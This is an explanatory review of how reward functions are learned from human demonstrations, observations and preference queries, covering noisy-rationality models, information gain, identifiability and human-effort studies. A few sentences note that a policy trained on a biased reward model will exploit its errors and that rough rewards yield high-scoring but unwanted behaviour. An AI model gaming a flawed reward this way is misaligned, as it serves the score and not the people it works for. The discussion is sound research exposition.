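# Choosing between demonstrations, observations and preference queries when human data are hard to collect or noisy

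## What are demonstrations, observations and preference queries, and what does a system learn from each?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and adjusts to score higher next time. Somebody has to supply the score, which is easy for a board game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples where it is hard, scrambling an egg and cleaning a table. The score for these tasks has to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write a good one. A rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

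Researchers therefore try to get the missing information from people. A person can show the machine what to do (a demonstration), be filmed going about their ordinary activities (an observation), or say which of two behaviours is better (the answer to a preference query).

### A robot arm and a cup of coffee

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. The state at each moment consists of the arm's joint angles and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the person. In each state the arm takes an action, which is a small movement of its joints. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state. A trajectory, written ξ, is one run from start to finish, represented in this simulation as a sequence of 21 waypoints.

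A reward function scores trajectories. Merker and colleagues build theirs from features, which are measurable aspects of the motion. Each feature, added up along the trajectory, gets a weight:

R(ξ) = w₁ · (distance to laptop) + w₂ · (distance to person) + w₃ · (height above table) + w₄ · (uprightness of cup)

The weights represent what the person wants. Someone who has already lost a laptop to a spilt drink will have a large w₁. The table also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and their weights are zero. The learner has to recover the weights from data. A weighted sum is convenient, but Christiano and colleagues use a neural network for the same purpose. The same terms apply to language models, where the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next piece of text and the trajectory is the finished answer.

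### Who does what, and who picks the situations

| Source | What the person does | What the record holds | Who decides which situations it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides the arm by hand or by remote control, in order to teach it | Every state and every action | The person, from whatever starting points the designer sets |
| Observation | Carries their own coffee, for their own reasons | States, often without the actions and always without the reasons | Nobody: the record covers whatever happened |
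| Preference query | Watches two movements of the arm and picks the better | Both trajectories and the choice | The learning software, which picks the pair |

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) call the robot passive during a demonstration, because the person produces the whole trajectory, and active during a query, because the robot chooses what to show. If the robot is unsure only about how close it should pass to a laptop, it can show two trajectories that differ only in their distance from the laptop, whereas a person giving a demonstration may never cover that case.

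Demonstrations include the expert's actions, while observations contain only the sequence of states, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025). *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal and Mehta, 2025) surveys methods that learn from observations, which are useful because an expert's actions are often hard to obtain. For example, a video of a barista shows where the cup went but not the forces in the barista's wrist.

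Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, instead distinguish behavior by its purpose. A literal person just does the task, while a pedagogic person does it in a way meant to teach, perhaps moving much farther around a laptop than necessary to show that it should be avoided. Whether a person meant to teach is separate from whether their actions were recorded. For example, the log of a human-driven car may contain every turn of the wheel even though the driver wasn't trying to teach anyone. A record that lacks either the actions or the intent to teach is safer to treat as an observation. Milli and Dragan also prove that, in a game where the person and robot share the same goal, interpreting a literal person as a teacher always does worse than interpreting a teacher literally. When the purpose is unclear, it is therefore better to start with the literal interpretation.

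### How the data become behaviour

Behavioural cloning is the simplest use of demonstrations. The designer collects pairs of state and action, trains a network to output the demonstrated action in each state, and lets the network control the arm. Developers of language models use the same method in supervised fine-tuning, which follows the initial training on large amounts of general text. The model learns to reproduce example answers, which serve as the demonstrations. Cloning neither needs nor produces a reward function. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the network can fall back on the motions it learned, but it has not learned their purpose.

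Cloning from observations needs an extra step because the record has no actions to copy. One older method uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates which action led from one state to the next, and then copies the estimated actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn why an expert does a task, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast with learning how the expert does it. The method assumes that the person was pursuing some reward, more or less competently. It searches for reward weights that make the recorded trajectories look like good choices compared with the others the person could have produced. Ordinary reinforcement learning or planning then finds a policy that scores well under those weights. The method is attractive because this last step can be repeated when the table changes. However, it needs a theory of how people choose, and if that theory is wrong,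 the weights will be wrong as well.

Preference queries usually feed a reward model. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run side by side:

1. The current policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the model predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, out of the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared.
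3. Supervised training fits the reward model to all the answers so far.

The people in these experiments were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds to answer each query. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. None of them could have demonstrated the backflip by controlling the robot's joints. Much of the method's value is that people only need to recognise good behaviour when they see it.

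### The two standard formulas

Both inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling need a rule that connects what a person wants to what the person does. The usual one is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. For demonstrations it takes this form:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ))

The probability that a person demonstrates trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its reward, at a rate set by the rationality coefficient β. Suppose the arm could take three paths: one well clear of the laptop, with reward 2, one close to it, with reward 1, and one over the keyboard, with reward 0. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose each path. At β = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At β = 3, the probability of the clear path is 95%, and it approaches 100% as β goes to infinity.

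The formula treats the person as choosing a whole trajectory at once, which nobody can do when chance affects what happens (the person at the table shifts, the cup slips). *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the same exponential rule to each action, based on the reward that action is expected to lead to.

For a preference query, the choice is between two trajectories, A and B, and the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

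P(A preferred to B) = exp(β · R(A)) / [exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B))]

Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(A) − R(B)])), so the probability depends on the rewards only through their difference. Between the clear path and the rather close one, the difference is 1, and the person picks the clear path 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Adding ten points to every trajectory's reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward scale. Doubling β while halving every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data alone can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Designers therefore set the zero point and the scale by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a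 constant spread.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for good enough. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount, the probability distribution that adds the least further assumption (the one with maximum entropy) is exponential. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. This is a reasonable argument for using the exponential as a default, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative that marketing researchers use widely, the random-utility model, in which people always choose the option they value most but their valuations vary randomly.

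Many designers leave β out, which amounts to setting it at 1, or use one fixed value for every kind of data. Ghosal and colleagues argue against both, because steering an arm with seven joints is harder than choosing between two videos. They also find that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the clear path really is better by 1 and the person, distracted, picks the other. Under the true reward function, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives this slip a probability of 27%, while one that assumes β = 10 gives it about one in 22,000, so for the second learner a single slip nearly rules out the true reward function. If the person never slips, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of the data at any β, and a low guess only leaves the learner less certain than it could be. They advise guessing low or, better, measuring β by giving people a known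 reward function to pursue and fitting β to their answers. In their experiments, four such reward functions with five answers each were enough to do much better than the default when people were very noisy.

### Everything as a choice

The two formulas differ only in what the person could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues turned this into a general recipe, reward-rational choice. It asks for a set of options C, from which the person chose, and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory of the robot. The probability of choosing option c is then

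P(c) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

C contains the two trajectories on the screen in a preference query, and every trajectory the person might have produced in a demonstration. These options are already trajectories, so they need no translation. When a person can switch the arm off in mid-reach, the options are to press the button or leave it alone, and these must be translated into the trajectories "stop here and stay still" and "carry on as planned". Someone who presses the button has in effect compared those two trajectories and chosen the first.

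Observations can also be written as choices. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or over a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, the people who live there have evidently been walking around it, which gives the robot evidence about their wishes even though it hasn't seen them walk. Corrections and ratings, which are neither full demonstrations nor comparisons, can be written as choices too, with a little more work.

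If every piece of data is treated as a choice, the learner can combine them all with the same calculation. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of each choice the person made under that reward function, and rescales so the probabilities sum to one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops this way. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) also assumes one hidden reward function behind all the data, but uses a separate probability model for each kind, because a choice among options is a poor description of some kinds, such as the moment when a supervisor loses patience.

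The recipe relies on the strong assumption that one reward function underlies everything a person does, whether steering, answering or reaching for the switch. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this, arguing that people act for reasons that no single utility function captures.

It also assumes that the learner knows which options the demonstrator had. If a short cable kept the demonstrator from swinging the arm wide, but the learner treats the wide path as available, it will infer that the person likes coffee near laptops. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such mistakes and finds that their effects vary widely, with some neither harmful nor helpful on average.

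Finally, the recipe assumes that errors are random, with serious errors rarer than minor ones and each error independent of the others. Of the recipe's assumptions, this is the one that people most visibly violate.

### Unavailable, noisy or wrong

"The human data are bad" can mean several things, and the remedies have little in common.

Sometimes people cannot provide the data a system needs. Bıyık and colleagues note that robot arms with many joints are often too difficult for people to operate, and Christiano and colleagues make the same point about robots whose bodies are nothing like ours. Preference queries can fail too. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The person can answer but can't perceive the difference, so the system learns nothing from the answer. More effort from the same people on the same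 task won't help in these cases, so the designer needs a different question or a different source of data.

Noise is different because random errors tend to cancel out. If a person picks the better of two trajectories only 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers to the same question will be right about 98% of the time. Collecting the extra answers takes time and money, but the noisily rational model can represent the noise with a lower β. Under Bradley-Terry, errors vanish as the gap between the options grows, whereas real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. A common refinement is to allow for these slips, as Christiano and colleagues do by assuming that one answer in ten is random.

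When human data are biased, collecting more of them can make a learner more confident in a wrong conclusion. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A noisily rational model that assumes the goal is a short route treats each day's choice as an independent error and confidently predicts route B on the fifth day. A learner that has to infer the goal would make the opposite mistake and become increasingly certain that the commuter prefers the longer route, when the commuter may just be taking it out of habit.

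The same thing happens to reward models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose condition while they work, such as fatigue, tilts their answers in a consistent direction on certain prompts. Even a small tilt, which moves an even choice from 50% to 53%, equals a reward difference of 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. Collecting more answers from the same tilted raters won't remove this error, and a policy trained to maximise the reward will exploit it. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) offers loose support from experiments that corrupted part of the human ratings used to train a scoring model. With random noise in 30% of the ratings, the model still explained more than half of the variance in preferences; with systematic distortions in 50%, it explained less than 40%. These results aren't directly comparable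 because the shares of corrupted ratings differ.

The distinction between noise and bias is not strict, because fitting β can help with both. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with known systematic biases and found that fitting β improved the inferred rewards, even though the model was wrong about the kind of error. A lower β leaves the bias in place but keeps the learner from relying too heavily on the biased data.

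It also isn't always clear from the data which problem applies. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person demonstrating the coffee task concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets the distance to the laptop vary. The variation looks like noise, but standard inverse reinforcement learning infers from it that the laptop doesn't matter. This is a systematic error, and more demonstrations given with the same divided attention would reinforce it. The paper formalizes the problem by giving each feature its own β, so that the probability of a demonstration depends on the product of the feature's β and its weight. When the person pays no attention to the laptop, that β is zero and so is the product, whatever the weight. The demonstrations then fit equally well whether the person cares a great deal about protecting the laptop or not at all.

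## How much does each kind of data reveal about what a person wants?

A demonstration given with divided attention can leave the laptop's weight completely open, while a single well-chosen question might settle it. To compare such cases, researchers use information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function after one more piece of data. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, whose unit is the bit:

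H = −Σ p · log₂ p, with the sum running over the candidate reward functions and p the probability of each.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A random choice among four equally likely candidates has an entropy of 2 bits, because two error-free yes-or-no answers would identify the right one.

### Four reward functions, counted in bits

Suppose the person at the table wants the robot arm to carry the cup either wide of the laptop or directly past it, and either high or low. The learner starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25%.

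The learner shows two movements at the same height, one wide and one direct, and 90% of the time the person picks the one they prefer. If they pick the wide one, Bayes' rule raises the two "wide" candidates to 45% each and lowers the two "direct" candidates to 5% each. Entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.47, an information gain of 0.53 bits. The opposite answer would give the same gain.

Even a flawless answer to this question would gain only 1 bit. The formula for information gain can be turned around to show why:

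information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function)

An answer with two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and the second term can only reduce the total. In the example, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 gamble. A choice among K options provides at most log₂ K bits.

In a demonstration, the person steers the arm along one of four trajectories, each ideal under one of the candidates. If they produce the right trajectory 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the gain in information is 0.64 bits. If they produce the right one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the gain is 1.76 bits.

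| Data | Reliability | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Two comparisons, one about the route and one about the height | 90% each | 1.06 bits |
| Six comparisons, three about each | 90% each | 1.72 bits |
| One demonstration | 60% | 0.40 bits |
| One demonstration | 70% | 0.64 bits |
| One demonstration | 97% | 1.76 bits |

The third comparison about the route adds less than the first because the learner can already partly predict the answer. The table also leaves out the time and effort each answer takes.

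### When a comparison reveals more than a demonstration

Bıyık and colleagues say that a comparison is much less informative than a demonstration because it can reveal at most one bit. A real demonstration can reveal far more than the 2 bits in the example, since a person steering a robot arm can produce an enormous number of trajectories. Bıyık (2022) similarly says in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration shows what the person did at every time step, while a comparison shows one choice between two finished runs.

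But the ceiling matters only when a person is reliable enough to get near it. In the example, a demonstration reveals less than a single comparison with 90% reliability once the demonstration's own reliability drops below about 66%. That could be because the comparison is the easier task. Ghosal and colleagues removed that difference by giving demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops the same rationality coefficient β. Their simulated person moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the learner had to infer the value of each of four colours. Demonstrations revealed the most when β was high, but comparisons did when it was low.

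The proposed explanation is that demonstrations and comparisons give the person different options. Most paths a robot arm could take stay far from the laptop, so they are acceptable whether or not the person worries about laptops. A careless demonstrator will often produce one of these paths, which teaches the learner almost nothing about that preference. A comparison can offer just two paths, either of which would be an informative choice, so even a careless answer gives the learner some evidence.

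Comparisons have a drawback too, because the learner must decide what to ask about. If a person might care strongly about any one of twenty things, they will usually have no preference when asked about one of them, whereas a good demonstrator will show the relevant one without being asked. Comparisons therefore work best when few things remain uncertain. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, the learner gained a lot of information from demonstrations at first, but the gains then levelled off, which is one argument for following demonstrations with queries.

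### Confident and wrong

These figures are correct only if the learner has the right model of the person's errors. Suppose the person wants the cup carried wide and low, but the joystick makes it awkward to hold the arm down, so every demonstration is wide and high. The learner still assumes 70% reliability with errors spread evenly.

| Demonstrations seen | Probability of "wide and high" (wrong) | Probability of "wide and low" (right) | Remaining uncertainty |
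|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 1.36 bits |
| 2 | 94% | 1.9% | 0.41 bits |
| 3 | 99% | 0.3% | 0.09 bits |

The learner calculates that it has gained 1.91 of the 2 available bits, but it would have done better with no data at all. Information gain measures only how certain the learner becomes.

Data from another source can correct the error, though slowly. Comparing two videos doesn't involve the joystick, so this person could correctly choose the low path. If we assume each answer is 90% reliable, it would take three such answers in a row to make "wide and low" more probable than "wide and high". Ghosal and colleagues similarly observe that when people misjudge how the world responds to their actions, the mistake distorts their demonstrations but not their comparisons of two runs that have already happened.

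Fitting β can help even when people are biased, but how much depends on the bias. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the demonstrators were both short-sighted and drawn to extreme rewards. A learner with β fixed at 1 lost 37% of the possible gain in reward over acting at random, one that fitted β lost 11%, and one given the exact biases lost 5%. Fitting β made no difference when the demonstrators were too optimistic about their luck.

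### What unlimited data would leave open

Some uncertainty remains however much data the learner collects, even if its model of the person is perfect. This is the problem of identifiability.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that these always include a reward of zero for everything. If nothing earns any reward, all behaviour is equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that the zero reward still fits even when the learner can place the person in any sequence of environments.

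The noisily rational model rules out a zero reward in most cases. Under that model, a person with zero reward picks every trajectory with equal probability, so someone who keeps away from the laptop 95 times out of 100 must have some preference. Assuming that people make mistakes therefore has a real advantage, but it doesn't make the reward function unique. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what remains ambiguous for each kind of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two transformations of the reward function account for most of this ambiguity.

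Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount rate, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose Φ is 5 when the cup is on the window side of the table and 0 elsewhere. The new reward function adds reward when the arm moves the cup to the window side and subtracts reward when the arm moves it back. Over a whole run, these changes add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so no behaviour becomes better or worse relative to the others.

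Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If a fast arm swing spills the coffee half the time, a reward of +2 for a delivery and −2 for a spill averages 0, and swapping the two rewards leaves the average at 0.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Reward functions that remain equally plausible |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | All those that make the same actions best wherever the expert goes |
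| Demonstrations by a noisily rational person | Those that differ by potential shaping or redistribution |
| Noisily rational comparisons of whole runs | Those that differ by potential shaping, with Φ equal at all starting points |
| Noisily rational comparisons of clips of any length | Only one |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least all positive multiples of the true one, and in some environments many more |

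None of these sources settles the reward for events that can't happen in the environment where people gave the data.

The last two rows of the table imply that a person who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, because the error rate shows how strong a preference is. A person who chooses the clear path over the rather close one 73% of the time at β = 1 must value it 1 point more, whereas a person who chooses it every time might value it 1 point more or 1,000 points more. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on errors following the assumed formula exactly. It also requires a known β, without which the scale of the rewards can't be determined, and it requires that people judge clips by their total reward, unlike in the rival regret model of preferences. We shouldn't expect such precision from a few hundred real answers.

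*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of data as a constraint that rules out some reward functions. The reward functions consistent with all the data form the feasible set. If the data say only that run A is at least as good as run B, every reward function that scores A no lower than B remains, including the one that is zero everywhere. If the data say that the person picks A over B exactly 73% of the time, only reward functions with one particular difference between the two scores remain.

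Adding another kind of data narrows the set of reward functions that could describe what the person wants only if it rules out some that the existing data allow. Skalse and colleagues note that most data sources leave similar ambiguities when they come from a single environment, and they expect collecting data in several environments to help more.

### When the ambiguity does harm

Ambiguity about the reward function often does no harm. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, the learner can pick any of them. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for most kinds of data when the system computes an optimal policy for the environment in which people gave the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend partly on chance. They might establish that a quick delivery is better than a slow one and that both are better than a spill. But whether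 to accept a 5% risk of a spill to save time depends on how much worse the spill is, which can't be determined from a ranking.

Errors in the learned rewards are more dangerous in a new environment. Suppose that for the arm whose fast swing spills the coffee half the time, the learner has inferred the reversed rewards, −2 for a delivery and +2 for a spill. The error doesn't show in the original kitchen, because the swing is worth 0 on average under either set of rewards. But if a lid on the cup cuts spills to 10% of fast swings, the swing is really worth 1.6 on average, while the learner values it at −1.6 and avoids it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the new environment responds differently to an action, demonstrations place essentially no limit on that action's learned value. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as they do here.

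Comparisons have an advantage in this case because the person judges what happened. One reliable choice between a delivery and a spill would show that the rewards were reversed. Comparisons of whole runs leave potential shaping undetermined, but this ambiguity is harmless because shaping preserves the best policy however the environment responds. Neither source helps with situations that never arose during training.

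A milder form of the problem appeared when Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block. When the reward function was inferred from five demonstrations, in many cases the arm didn't try to reach the goal during testing. The researchers found that the learner had sometimes put too much weight on avoiding the block. This caused no visible problem in the training layout, but in one test layout the block was closer to the arm, and the penalty for passing it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

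Designers can respond by adding knowledge or by planning for the worst case. As an example of added knowledge, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the reward function becomes unique if the designer knows some policy that earns zero on average in every state. Staying still might be such a policy for the arm, but the designer would have to be sure of that. The same paper cites a proof that data from sufficiently different environments guarantee a successful transfer even if the reward function never becomes unique.

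Lazzati and Metelli choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the feasible set, whereas most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the truth. Suppose two reward functions remain, and the robot in the new kitchen can take path A, B or C. Under one reward function the three paths fall short of the best by 0, 10 and 2 points, and under the other by 10, 0 and 3. A learner that picks a reward function arbitrarily will take A or B and may lose 10 points. Lazzati and Metelli would choose C, which can lose at most 3. The designer can also use this worst-case loss to judge whether the data are good enough, and needs more data if 3 points is too much to lose. The approach is hard to compute in general, and their algorithm covers only the narrower task of judging how much better one policy is than another.

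### Choosing the question

In a preference query, the learner picks the pair, so it can look for the one that will reveal the most. An obvious rule is to ask the question whose answer it is least able to predict. In volume removal, a popular version of this rule, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the person's answer under that candidate, and chooses the question expected to remove the most total probability.

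*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a learner picks questions to remove as much probability as possible from its candidate descriptions of what a person wants, a question with two identical options is an optimal choice. If both videos show the same movement, the person picks each with a probability of 50% whatever they want. Either answer halves the probability of every candidate, and no two-way question can remove more than half on average. But the learner gains no information, because rescaling the probabilities to add up to one returns them to their original values. The method works in practice only because the software that searches for questions tends to get stuck on other solutions, which happen to be more useful.

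Information gain avoids this. In the formula given earlier, the first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when they know what they want. The best question is hard for the learner to predict and easy for the person to answer:

- For two identical movements, the learner's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's is 1 bit, so the gain is zero.
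- For the wide and direct paths, they are 1 bit and 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.
- For a tidy delivery and a cup thrown at the wall, both are close to zero, and so is the gain.

The question about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour also reveals little by this measure. If people answer it correctly 51% of the time, each answer yields about 0.0003 bits, so it would take at least 1,800 answers to match one answer about the laptop.

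Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four simulated robot and driving tasks. They then asked each participant 30 questions, half chosen by each method, without revealing which was which. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 about a real robot arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. The researchers also showed the final behaviour in the driving and tossing tasks, and people preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions.

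Another improvement is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference that a person reliably notices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

The probability of choosing B has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". Take two paths whose rewards differ by 1. With a forced choice at β = 1, the person picks the worse path 27% of the time. With the "about equal" option and δ = 1, they pick the better path 50% of the time, the worse one 12%, and "about equal" 38%. If the learner starts with no idea which path is better, the expected information gain rises only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.18 bits, but the person gives less than half as many wrong answers. The "about equal" option also fixes the worst fault of volume removal, because a pair of identical movements is no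 longer a perfect solution. Information gain still did better in the simulations.

The same calculation can determine when the learner should stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if each question carries a penalty, the learner should stop as soon as no available question would provide more information than its penalty. To apply the rule, a designer has to express the person's time in bits, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other.

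Picking the best question at each step is also not guaranteed to give the best series of questions. The 2019 paper offered such a guarantee, but Bıyık and colleagues state in their longer 2020 paper that information gain lacks the mathematical property the guarantee requires.

A more practical weakness is that the learner chooses questions using its model of the person, so a wrong β can lead it to choose worse questions as well as misinterpret the answers. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people on the coloured grid, using slippery controls that made demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β to each person helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the learner could choose between the two, because it could then identify comparisons as the better source for these people. The sample was small,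 but the result agrees with the simulations.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

A learner can gain a lot of information about a reward function without behaving any better, for example by learning which of two paths is preferred when it would never take either. So it also helps to measure how well systems perform after learning from each kind of data. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, but they used no human feedback. Software generated every answer from the true reward function or from policies already trained to perform well.

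They simulated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations
- corrections, which pair a clip with a better one from the same starting point
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- descriptive preferences, which compare two such groups.

The ten environments included six simulated walking, running and swimming bodies, a robot arm and three driving tasks. The dataset held 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps for each kind of feedback, except descriptions, for which it held 10,000 groups. Using equal numbers simplifies the comparison but doesn't account for human time, since one demonstration may take a person far longer than one rating. The demonstrations were also used in an unusual way, because the reward model learned from them only that an expert's clip is better than a random one.

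Comparisons are the standard choice, but they had no general advantage. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually gave the best results, while demonstrations did best for the swimming body. Several kinds of feedback matched the expert policies in some environments, but in others, such as the four-legged Ant, all of them did much worse than training on the true reward.

Metz and colleagues then added random noise. Reward models trained on descriptions were least affected, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect the noise kept the model from giving too much weight to pairs of nearly equal clips. Because the noise had no consistent bias, these results don't apply to errors like the one with the joystick.

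Surprisingly, policy performance was only weakly related to how closely the learned reward matched the true reward. In the Ant environment, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true ones, but the policies were mediocre. In the Humanoid environment, the correlation was lower, particularly with demonstrations, but the policies came close to expert level.

The identifiability results help explain the Humanoid case, since potential shaping can greatly change a reward function without changing the best policy. Ghosal and colleagues found something similar on their grid, where underestimating β made the inferred rewards less accurate but the resulting behaviour hardly any worse. The Ant case may have a different cause. The researchers measured correlation on recorded clips, but a policy in training can reach situations that no clip covers, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.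 Either way, a designer has to test the policy that a reward model produces to know whether the model is good enough.

Metz and colleagues also tried averaging the six reward models, hoping their errors would cancel. For the HalfCheetah body, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. For the Walker2d body, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to models whose predictions were less certain didn't reliably fix this. Early experiments suggested that a well-chosen subset works better than all six.

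## What does each kind of data cost the people who provide it?

The bit counts so far leave out the person's time and effort. Many roboticists assume that comparing two behaviours is easier than demonstrating one. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (Bıyık, 2025) says that people often find it easier to select the better movement than to guide a robot through the task by hand. The article adds that each comparison reveals so little that a robot may need many more of them. The total time and effort therefore depend on how much each answer takes and how many answers the robot needs.

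### Is comparing easier than showing?

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested how much effort each answer took for 144 online participants. Half worked on a computer game in which a lunar lander has to touch down upright between two flags, and the other half on captions for photographs. Everyone tried four ways of teaching, with five questions for each, and the researchers varied the order.

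| Way of teaching | Lunar lander | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander with four keys | Type a one-word caption |
| Labelling | Give one video a thumbs up or down | Give one caption a thumbs up or down |
| Comparing | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of a video with a slider | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption |

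The software timed each answer, and participants rated their confidence in it. After each set of five answers, they rated their mental effort, their frustration, how complex the method was, and how easy it was to use.

Marking was the most demanding in both tasks. It took the longest, and people rated it the most effortful, the most frustrating and the hardest to use. Showing and labelling were the least demanding overall.

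Comparing did worse than the common claim suggests. On the lander, it took significantly longer than showing or labelling, probably because a person has to watch two landings to compare them but flies only one to demonstrate. People were also less confident in their comparisons, and rated comparing as more effortful than labelling but not significantly different from showing. On the photographs, comparing took about as long as the other two methods, but people were again less confident in it.

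People didn't always prefer the easiest method. Both groups ranked comparing second and marking last. The lander group ranked showing first and labelling third, and the photograph group did the reverse.

A second measure of mental load gave conflicting results. Participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the theory that busy people react more slowly. On the lander, they reacted more slowly while showing than while labelling, perhaps because their hands were already on the controls. On the photographs, they reacted fastest while marking, which they had rated the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower tasks gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle.

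The researchers deliberately chose the simplest version of each method, so demonstrating in this study meant pressing four keys or typing one word. Steering a robot arm with seven joints is much harder, and a 2026 experiment found preference queries far less physically demanding than guiding an arm by hand. The study also measured how people felt about their answers, not how good the answers were, so a participant could feel confident and still crash the lander. The results are good evidence that comparing isn't always easier than demonstrating, but they don't establish that demonstrating is easier on a real robot.

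The time a comparison takes also depends on the length of the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even very short clips, and that for longer clips the time to answer grew roughly linearly with clip length. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame of video. They used the shortest clips for which the time still grew roughly linearly. A designer can't always cut behaviour into short clips, though. A person comparing two long reports written by a language model may have to read both in full.

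### How much data current systems use

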